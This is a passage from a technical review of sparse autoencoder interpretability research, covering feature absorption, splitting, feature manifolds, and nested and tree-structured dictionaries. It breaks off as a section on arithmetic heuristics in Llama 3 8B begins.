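The SAEs in that study minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Suppose a network represents mathematics, algebra and geometry with three directions, p, a and g, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Every algebra text produces the activation p + a, every geometry text produces p + g, and the two kinds of text are equally common.

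If the dictionary has only one feature, the direction that leaves the least error is 2p + a + g, scaled to length 1. This direction is mostly "mathematics", with a little of each branch, and it leaves an average squared error of 0.5. With two features, the dictionary can split this general feature into p + a and p + g, which leaves no error.

Adding a third feature doesn't recover "mathematics". A dictionary with p, a and g as separate features would also leave no error, but each text would need two features with an activation of 1 each, for a total activation of 2. The split dictionary has a lower penalty because each text needs only one feature, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore leaves out the parent direction, even though we built it into the example. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes a similar point more generally: dictionary learning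 "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting isn't evidence that the network has no hierarchy.

Now suppose that some mathematical texts belong to neither branch and produce p alone. A feature along p is then useful, but to keep the penalty low, it should fire only on these texts. An analyst who looked at its top examples would probably label it "mathematics" without noticing that it doesn't fire on algebra or geometry.

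### Features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this problem the name feature absorption. Their proof concerns a parent f₁ and a child f₂ that never occurs without it. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's feature detects f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the child's feature detects f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but when both concepts are present the parent's feature has an activation of only 1 − δ. The average penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

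P(both)(2 − δ) + P(parent only)

In the toy data, the parent is present in 25% of samples and the child in 5%, so full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE trained on these data learned to absorb the parent. When the same concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the proof covers only dictionaries of one form and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also doesn't fix the length of the output directions, so it overstates how much absorption lowers the penalty in many SAEs. If every direction must have length 1, full absorption lowers the penalty only to about 0.27, a smaller reduction that still favors absorption during training.

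Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a concept whose correct answers they knew, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and then found the SAE features that best matched it. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes, even though the activations contained the information.

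In one SAE with about 16,000 features, a feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. But the feature didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its output direction had a small component along the probe's direction. This component was about a fifth of the "starts with S" feature's, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

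Ablating the "short" feature affected the spelling answer far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component of the feature's output along the probe's direction before ablating the feature, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The information about the letter S therefore came from that component.

This is a problem for anyone who builds supernodes from labels. An analyst looking for "starts with S" on the word "short" would find no active feature with that label. Part of the "short" feature's output fits a "starts with S" group and the rest fits a group about length, but a partition can't put the feature in both.

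Splitting without absorption does less harm. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words with a capital L and another for words with a lowercase l. The two features together detect the letter much better than either does alone, and an analyst can easily merge them.

Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if none of the main features for a letter activated, the probe was right, and one other feature clearly had the largest effect when ablated. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where the main feature activates weakly or where several features together absorb the letter. The method also fails after layer 17 of Gemma, because attention has already moved the letter information to a later position.

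*SAEBench* (2025) later replaced the ablation step with a comparison of how much the main features and the others contribute along the probe's direction. This extends the test to late layers, but it no longer shows directly that the absorbing feature affects the answer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also measures partial absorption, and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. Researchers have also tried to prevent absorption, for example by training nested dictionaries. *C²R* (2026) instead adds a penalty during training, and reports the lowest absorption among the designs it compares.

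### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Splitting also affects features that promote a word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, none of the features that promote "during" fired on all twelve test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add that these features appeared to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew, but they mention this only briefly and give no figure for how quickly generality falls.

The model raises the score of "during" on all twelve prompts, so it must do something in common each time. The dictionary has no feature for that shared effect alone, but merging the features that promote "during" recovers it, so this supernode reflects something real. It is harder to tell whether the differences between the features are also real. Each feature may represent a distinct context in which "during" fits, or training may have combined a general signal with whatever contexts were common.

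The second possibility seems likelier in an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. In GPT-2 small, a binary property concerning a name's position in a sentence was split across at least ten features. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no visible theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. The review still treats the split as a reason to test whether the features have different causal roles.

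### New features and recombined ones

If larger dictionaries only refined smaller ones, matching their features would give a family tree. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, stitched dictionaries together to test whether this holds. They used eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

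Stitching starts by adding one feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the stitched SAE now includes it twice. The feature is then a refined version of features in the smaller SAE and should replace them.

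Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compared the features' output directions instead. In the GPT-2 SAEs, they classed a feature as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The second-smallest SAE had 1,536 features, of which 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs where this feature fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The gap was about half as large in the larger SAE (2.52 and 2.23).

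Leask and colleagues linked the remaining features to their counterparts and swapped each linked group as a whole. They could then move step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding the novel features and swapping the groups, and both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average. The groups depend on the threshold for linking features, which they chose after exploring the data (0.4 for Gemma). A lower threshold adds links, and a single link can join two large groups.

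Some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in the smaller one, but a tree allows each feature only one parent. Leask and colleagues explain this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe every coloured shape with six features, two of them active at a time. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and needs only one active feature to describe each shape. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though they add no information.

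To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the output directions of another SAE's features. They trained it on the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each direction. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland and words that start with R.

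As a check, a language model read the descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the feature from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The check isn't fully independent, because each part's description drew on the features that contain it, including the one to be identified. But a part belongs to about 85 features on average, so a single feature probably had little effect on most descriptions.

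The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part with its closest match from such an SAE, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. Features in large dictionaries therefore seem to be built partly from features that small dictionaries already have. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, however. The rest may be specific to Einstein or rugby, or the meta-SAE may have missed further parts.

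In a family tree, each feature has one parent, but the Einstein feature would need at least six. An analyst who had to choose one would file it under science for a question about relativity and under German for a question about nationality. Both choices reflect something in the feature's direction, but keeping only one is the analyst's decision. A network of overlapping groups would describe such features better than a tree.

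### Parents that come back

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is one correct set of features. In their theory, small dictionaries recover the most common of these "atoms", and larger ones add rarer atoms without losing the common ones. A parent feature may disappear at intermediate sizes, but should return once the dictionary is large enough.

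They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger dictionary they trained. For hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, the dictionaries recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. In some cases, the parents became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then became easier to find again.

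The theory reaches a different conclusion from the earlier examples, in which splitting always helps, because it assumes a limit on how many features can be active at once instead of a penalty for each active feature. If the limit is two, describing a blue square with "blue" and "square" adds no penalty and leaves room in the dictionary for other concepts. Peng and colleagues stress that the limit has to suit the data.

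Their uniqueness theorem also requires the strengths of the atoms to vary freely. One direction is enough to describe every blue square if "blue" and "square" always have the same strength, as in our algebra example, where we fixed every strength at 1. It isn't enough if "blue" is sometimes stronger than "square" and sometimes weaker. So whether a feature in a large dictionary replaces its parts without loss depends on how independently the parts vary in the network.

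The results are good evidence that many features are stable across dictionary sizes, but 30% of the smaller dictionaries' features did not have a match at every larger size. Leask and colleagues also found some nearly identical features in dictionaries of different sizes, so the data in the two studies conflict less than the titles suggest. If Peng and colleagues are right, a general "say during" feature might reappear in a larger transcoder or one with a different sparsity. Ameisen and colleagues saw the opposite trend, although they studied a different kind of model and dictionary.

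### Pieces of a curve

A family's features may cover neighbouring stretches of a manifold, with no parent feature or parts among them. A manifold here means a curve or surface along which the network arranges a continuous quantity. Leask and colleagues report that in 2024 Engels and colleagues found a group of SAE features in GPT-2 whose combined output places the days of the week around a circle. A feature for one day then covers an arc of that circle.

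In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. With more features, the SAEs divided the circle into shorter arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly because shorter arcs reduce the error. In a rough calculation where each point activates only the nearest feature, the average squared error is about 0.18 with four evenly spaced features, 0.05 with eight and 0.006 with 24. Four features could also rebuild the circle exactly by pointing in both directions along two perpendicular axes. But nearly every point would need two active features, with a total activation of about 1.27 on average, while short arcs need only one feature per point, with an activation of about 1.

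Dividing a curve in this way could use up much of a large dictionary. Michaud and colleagues assume that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each manifold falls as n^−β when it gets n features. If β is smaller than α, the number of different concepts in a dictionary of N features grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, doubling the dictionary increases the number of concepts it covers by about 62%, not 100%. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts.

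Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real dictionaries behave this badly. When the points' distance from the centre also varied, their SAEs stopped adding pieces at about two features per dimension. This is probably because a feature fires when its input passes a threshold. On a circle of fixed radius, the threshold selects an arc, but a point farther out can pass the same threshold from a much wider range of angles. They think that real features vary in strength like this. They also found few active features with nearly identical directions in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, whereas many would be expected if thousands of features shared a curve.

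The best-studied example in a large model is how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already has. They found ten features that each fire over a range of counts. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, and they overlap, so two features are active for most counts.

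Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features lie along this curve, and moving from one feature to the next traces the curve closely, with slight kinks at the features.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they removed the subspace around it. This had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. Making this replacement within the six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line.

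The ten features are clearly a group, but summing their activations would discard most of the information, since one feature's activation falls as the next one's rises. The value of a supernode called "character count" should therefore be a position on the curve, because the total would fail the causal-variable test. A different dictionary could split the same group in the network into more or fewer features.

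Curves of this kind may be limited to certain quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in three open models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. They found curves covered by a series of features when the quantity could be worked out from the tokens themselves. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear shape. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also reports features in open models whose activation rises and falls over a range of character counts. Automatic labels often missed these features' role in counting, so software that groups features by their descriptions might not put them together.

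### Telling a tree, a bundle and a curve apart

These three structures can produce similar lists of features, since each gives a family of narrow features with related meanings. One way to tell them apart is to check which features fire together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, do this with a model from physics, the Ising model. It sets sᵢ to +1 when feature i is active and −1 when it isn't, and gives each pattern of activity the probability

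p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures whether features i and j tend to fire together, controlling for the other features. It is mostly positive when a few features jointly span a manifold, and strongly negative when each feature covers a separate region of the manifold. When many overlapping features cover the manifold together, the couplings have mixed signs. Bhalla and colleagues call this state dilution.

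Five kinds of SAE trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B showed mostly dilution. For manifolds such as days, colours and temperatures, the SAEs needed many more features than each manifold has dimensions.

The couplings also helped identify which features belong together. In a small comparison with three features each for colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three families clearly, while the similarity of output directions did not. Neighbouring pieces of a curve can point in quite different directions, so the groups in the stitching experiment, which rely on similar directions, could divide one curve among several groups. On a full SAE, the couplings recovered known manifolds and suggested a new one, for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard grouping features after training as a workaround.

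Negative couplings alone can't distinguish a curve from a tree, because features on separate branches of a tree, such as algebra and geometry, would also rarely fire together. The pattern among several features is more informative. Along a curve, each feature should overlap with its neighbours and exclude distant ones, as the character-count features do. This gives the family an order, which the children of one parent in a plain tree needn't have.

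Another test is to set the model's activations to a point between two members. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Blending two unrelated states could also shift the probabilities gradually, so this is limited evidence of a curve. Stronger evidence would be a point between two members that behaves like a third value. If the activations for 40 and 60 characters lie on the same curve, a point on the curve between them should make the model act as if the line had 50. We have no reason to expect a meaningful third value between topics such as algebra and geometry.

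We can test whether a feature is a bundle of parts by looking for the same parts in other features. If "German" is a real part of the Einstein feature, it should also appear in features for German places and composers, and replacing it with "French" should change the model's answers about Einstein's nationality but not about his physics. The meta-SAE provides evidence that features share parts. Causal evidence would require editing a part inside the model.

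Changing the dictionary size can also help distinguish a tree from a curve. In a tree, splitting should slow down once the dictionary has a feature for every real subtype, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest that the parent feature may then return. On a curve, a larger dictionary can keep dividing the curve into narrower pieces, and another training run can put the borders in different places. This may be one reason why dictionaries trained with different seeds contain different features.

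A family can also combine these structures. Bhalla and colleagues found that years lie on a manifold, but most of their SAEs had features for the decade and features for the last digit, which fire every ten years. The year 1987 is both a point on a curve and a combination of "1980s" and "ends in 7". An analyst could group its features with those for 1986 and 1988 or with those for 1977 and 1997, and either grouping would reflect structure in the dictionary.

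Giving each dictionary unit several dimensions, so that one unit can hold a whole curve, reduces splitting but doesn't end it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested such dictionaries on synthetic manifolds. Some manifolds still split, nearly always into exactly two units, even when there were only as many units as manifolds. The two units covered different dimensions of the curve, nearly at right angles, rather than different stretches of it. An analyst who grouped units by similar direction would therefore have kept them apart.

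## Dictionaries trained to be nested

As ordinary dictionaries grow, they tend to lose general features or leave gaps in them. Researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes and compare them, but this takes a lot of compute and leaves the general and narrow features in separate models. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead train one dictionary whose first part must also work as a small dictionary on its own. They call it a Matryoshka SAE, after the nested Russian dolls. Nabeshima (2024) published a version of the method in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* a week before the other researchers first posted theirs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. The two versions were independent and happened to share a name.

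### Several reconstructions from one dictionary

The features have a fixed order, and a prefix is the first m of them. If ĥₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m features, the loss adds up the errors for several values of m:

loss = Σₘ |h − ĥₘ|²

This leaves out a small term that keeps features from falling out of use. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five prefixes, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own. The next 4,096 join them in the second reconstruction, so they are most useful if they supply what the first group missed. Features in the first group affect all five reconstruction errors, while those in the last group affect only the fifth.

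Their Gemma SAEs keep only the largest activations in each batch of tokens, so that a chosen number of features, such as 40, are active per token on average. They use this method instead of a sparsity penalty.

Suppose an early "animal" feature stops firing on dogs because a later "dog" feature represents them instead. The full reconstruction doesn't get worse, but every smaller reconstruction that includes "animal" without "dog" does, so training penalizes the gap. This penalty only applies when some reconstruction includes the early feature without the later one. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 features, they take part in the same five reconstructions, and nesting adds no penalty for the gap.

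Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing random prefix sizes for each batch. A boundary can then fall between almost any two features, which gives a more gradual order. On Gemma, random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse, so the main experiments used fixed ones.

### Animal, dog and cat

Suppose a network represents "animal", "dog" and "cat" with three perpendicular vectors of length 1. A third of the texts are about dogs and produce animal + dog. Another third are about cats and produce animal + cat. The rest are about other animals and produce "animal" alone.

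A dictionary with three features could learn the three directions separately. It could also learn an absorbed version, with one feature for animal + dog, one for animal + cat, and an "animal" feature that fires only on other animals. Both rebuild every text exactly, but ordinary training favours the absorbed version because it uses one active feature per text instead of an average of 1.67.

The nested loss adds a prefix that contains only the first feature. In the separate version, "animal" alone leaves an error of 1 on dog and cat texts and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.67. In the absorbed version, the "animal" feature does not activate on dog and cat texts, so the error on those texts is 2 and the average is 1.33. Putting the animal + dog feature first would lower the average to 1, which is still worse than 0.67. The nested loss therefore favours the separate version, provided that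 the sparsity limit allows the extra active features. With a limit of one feature per text, it would favour the absorbed version again.

### Results on toy data and real models

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, in which a child appears only with its parent. In an ordinary SAE, the parents' features did not activate when their children were present. In the Matryoshka SAE they stayed active, and the learned directions matched the true ones, with only slight overlap.

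The same contrast appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both the general feature and the narrow ones.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active features per token, the results included:

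| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionary was thus slightly less accurate and took about 50% longer to train, but it had much less absorption and splitting. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variation in its features' directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary dictionary of the same size, so its features shared less with one another. On 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or an author's profession from a few features, the Matryoshka SAEs did better than ordinary ones, although the first post had reported mixed results on such tasks. Nesting gave no clear advantage on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which features of the board to look for.

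The Matryoshka SAEs also did best on two tests of concept removal. The first measures whether a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which every nurse is a woman, loses its bias when the gender features are removed. The second measures whether removing the features for one class, such as a profession, harms only the classifier for that class.

These two results should now count for little. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both tests fell during training when the test removed 500 features, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin also trained Matryoshka SAEs with one to four levels, using three seeds for each. At several settings of the two tests, a different variant scored best with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants, and four of those were measures of reconstruction.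 Chanin didn't audit the absorption measure, and the difference there, between 0.49 and 0.05, is much larger than the differences between similar SAEs.

Synthetic data provide a stronger test because the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built a data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, 10,880 of which belong to 128 trees, and trained five kinds of SAE on it with 4,096 features each. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, even though they explained less of the variance than most of the others. Their best F1 score for detecting when a feature is present was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the SAEs missed some of the available information.

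### Narrow levels mix correlated features

The first level of a Matryoshka SAE is in effect a small dictionary, and small dictionaries tend to mix correlated features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that when a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the feature it learns includes part of the other, which they call hedging. Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as dictionaries get narrower.

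Hedging also occurs in the animal example. Tilting the first feature towards both dog and cat lowers the loss, because two thirds of the texts contain one or the other. If it points along animal + 0.28 dog + 0.28 cat, the total nested loss falls from 0.67 to about 0.48. The feature still fires on every animal, so an analyst would probably label it "animal", but on a dog text it also adds some "cat". The later dog feature has to subtract this, and the cat feature has to subtract some "dog", so the two point partly in opposite directions.

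Chanin and colleagues measured the effect with a single feature and two concepts, a parent and a child. The parent was present in 25% of samples, and the child in 20% of those. The feature's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because the child never appears without the parent, so including some of the child's direction doesn't make the feature fire more often. When the two concepts tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative component of the second concept's direction.

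One test for hedging in Gemma 2 2B added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had included parts of the new ones, their directions should shift along the new features' directions as those parts move out. The controls were the shift along random directions and the shift in a copy of the SAE that received the same extra training but no new features. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. The first prefix in the main Gemma experiments has 2,048 features, which is well within the range where hedging is strong.

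In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which came to fire on links to CSS files, the style sheets of web pages. The old feature for "rel", an HTML attribute used in these links and elsewhere, changed most along the new feature's direction. It had apparently included part of the attribute's most common use, linking to style sheets.

Hedging adds some of the child to the parent's feature, and absorption takes some away, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin and colleagues gave each level's error its own weight. In a toy tree with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma, giving each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved probing and splitting compared with equal weights. But they point out that one weight can't balance every parent with every child. Bussmann and colleagues had instead based the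 weights on the number of new features in each level, and found more absorption. Both results fit a trade-off in which the inner levels prevent gaps but distort the general features.

### An order of features is not a tree

A Matryoshka SAE has levels, but it doesn't assign parents to features. A "dog" feature may come after an "animal" feature, but it also comes after thousands of unrelated features. An early position mainly shows that a feature helps reconstruct many inputs, so a feature for "the" could come very early without being the parent of anything.

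Features can also be ordered without nested training. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the importance of features in ordinary SAEs follows a power law, with a few features mattering a great deal and most mattering little. Keeping only the most important features, with different cutoffs, therefore also gives a series of nested dictionaries.

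An analyst who wants to draw a tree has to add the links afterwards. Bussmann and colleagues made an interactive viewer that links features from SAEs of different sizes when their activations are similar enough. Some features passed the threshold for several parents, but the viewer shows only the most similar one, so its trees simplify a network with overlapping branches.

Two features firing together is weak evidence that one is the parent of the other. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever a feature for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. A rule based on firing together would make the political feature a child of the time feature, even though the time feature was only weakly active on the political words. The same rule would have made another feature, which fired on about 20% of all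 tokens and had no clear meaning, the parent of most other features.

Cao and colleagues add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept, d*. The pair's score is

min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent)

where the other two vectors are the features' output directions. Both features must contribute to the child's concept for the score to be high. The political feature fails this test as a child of "time", while two features for more specific times pass.

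Their Tree SAE also builds the links into the dictionary. Every feature below the top level has one parent and can fire only when that parent fires. The loss adds up the errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training regularly moves unused children to parents whose inputs have a large total error. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had many more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka SAEs, with similar levels of absorption. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time.

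The links make the dictionary easier to explore, but they are weaker evidence about GPT-2 than they appear to be. The design allows a child to fire only when its parent does, and the loss pushes the parent's direction towards the child's concept. The software places unused children where there is error left to explain, whatever their meaning. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs still fail the second condition and that the rigid structure leaves many features unused. A single parent also can't suit composite features such as the one for Albert Einstein.

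### Picking features from what is left

Hierarchy can also come from how an SAE chooses which features to activate. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary SAE computes all activations at once, whereas matching pursuit picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. It stops after a fixed number of steps or, in the version described in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, when the remaining error is small enough or it keeps picking the same feature.

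This method is motivated by the way some networks seem to represent parent and child concepts at right angles, while sibling concepts overlap. Subtracting a chosen feature leaves a remainder at right angles to it, so the next feature chosen tends to describe something new.

Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka SAE separated the levels but made siblings point away from each other more than they should, as the dog and cat features do in our example. Matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the similarity between siblings, unless the siblings were very similar.

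This advantage didn't hold in larger tests. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that unrelated directions overlapped more, matching pursuit reconstructed the input better but recovered the features less well. It seems to use chance overlaps to rebuild the input. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with an ordinary SAE.

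The selection rule may explain the absorption. Suppose a text contains "animal" with strength 1.2 and "dog" with strength 1. If the dictionary has a separate feature for each concept, matching pursuit picks "animal" first and then "dog". But if it also has a combined animal + dog feature, matching pursuit picks that one first, because its match is 2.2/√2, or about 1.56, and almost nothing is left for "animal". The order depends on strength rather than generality, so with only the separate features, matching pursuit would pick "dog" first in a text where "dog" was stronger. Costa and colleagues present the method as a tool for studying certain structures rather than as a better SAE, and they warn that it may work poorly for flat or entangled concepts.

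### General features that change between runs

If the first level contained the network's main concepts, we would expect another training run to find many of the same ones. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) argue in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nesting doesn't guarantee such consistency across runs or sparsity levels. They tried to find a core of features that stay useful.

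They began with a published Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B and estimated how much each feature in its smallest prefix affects the model's next-token loss. The estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the sensitivity of the loss along its output direction. They kept the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the total as the core. They then copied only these features' encoder directions, reset everything else, and trained again. After seven cycles, 197 features had stayed in the core through the last two rounds of selection.

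Few of the copied directions remained important from cycle to cycle with 20 to 80 active features per token, but many more did with 160 or 320. As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of random directions, and it almost stopped using them. The 197 features are therefore much more useful than random directions. But each cycle inherited these features' detecting directions from the previous one, so their survival doesn't show that independent runs would find them. A feature may also play a different role after retraining, because its threshold and output can change.

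### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the network

A Matryoshka SAE usually has general features early in its dictionary and narrow ones late because its loss favours that arrangement. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence that the network organises its concepts in the same way.

Nested training could create a parent that the network doesn't have. Suppose dog texts and cat texts each activate one direction, with no shared "animal" direction, and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.15 by chance, which is about the average between a feature and its closest neighbour in SynthSAEBench. If the first level has room for one feature, a mixture of the two directions leaves an error of 0.43, while either direction alone leaves 0.49. The mixture would fire on both dog and cat texts, so an analyst would see an "animal" feature. A tight sparsity limit would discourage the mixture, because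 each text would need a second feature alongside it for an exact reconstruction.

Some results are still informative because the nested loss didn't produce them directly. For example, a single feature for a first letter matches information that linear probes find in the network's activations, and the earlier ablations on "short" showed that the network uses this information for spelling. This supports the general feature but doesn't show that the network treats "short" as a child of "starts with S".

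Bussmann and colleagues also measured the language model's loss after replacing Gemma's activations with SAE reconstructions. Gemma predicted the next token about as well with reconstructions from Matryoshka SAEs as with those from ordinary SAEs with many active features, although the Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance. The variance they missed may therefore matter less to the model. But this test used the whole dictionary, so it can't show whether the levels are real.

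The success on synthetic trees shows that nesting can help recover an existing hierarchy, but not that the data are hierarchical wherever nesting helps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of their trees, the correlations between features and how often features fire, and Matryoshka SAEs generally stayed ahead at recovering features. So a better score from a nested dictionary is a poor measure of how hierarchical the data are.

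A more direct control would be to train the same nested dictionary on synthetic features that are as common and as crowded as those in SynthSAEBench but have no parents. Any parent-child pairs that passed both of Cao and colleagues' conditions would be false, and their number would give a baseline for real models. Networks with random weights would provide a second baseline. For Tree SAEs, researchers could also assign the children to parents at random and count how many pairs still pass after training.

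Even a count well above these baselines would not show whether the network uses the levels. Testing that requires intervening on the parent and child features separately. If "animal" and "dog" are separate steps in the network, replacing the dog feature with the cat feature while leaving "animal" alone should change the answer to "What sound does it make?" but not to "Is it alive?". Removing "animal" should change the answer to the second question for dogs, cats and horses alike.

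## Arithmetic neurons sorted into heuristic types

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2025; first posted October 2024) sorts individual neurons by the numerical rules they seem to follow. Arithmetic makes this easier because a researcher can run a model on every problem up to some size and knows the right answer to each. By contrast, nobody can list every text on which an "animal" feature ought to fire, so it is hard to say exactly what such a feature does.

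*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concludes that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely. The alternatives were a general algorithm, such as the column method children learn, and a memorised table of answers.

In the running example, the model completes "226-68=" with 158. One neuron fires because 68 leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 50, and the neuron responds to remainders between 5 and 25. Another fires when the result is between 150 and 180, and a third when the result ends in 8. The last two rules together leave 158, 168 and 178 as candidates. A further rule, such as "the result leaves 4 when divided by 7", would leave only 158. The real neurons add to the candidates' logits rather than ruling any out, and the model outputs the candidate with the highest total.

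### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

To find the important components, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a prompt such as "226-68=" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21+17=". A component is important if the swap makes the correct answer, 158, less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, more likely. Only a few attention heads were important, and the main ones each copy information about one number or the operator to the final position, at the "=" sign. The MLPs in the second half of the model then build the answer there. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at that position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

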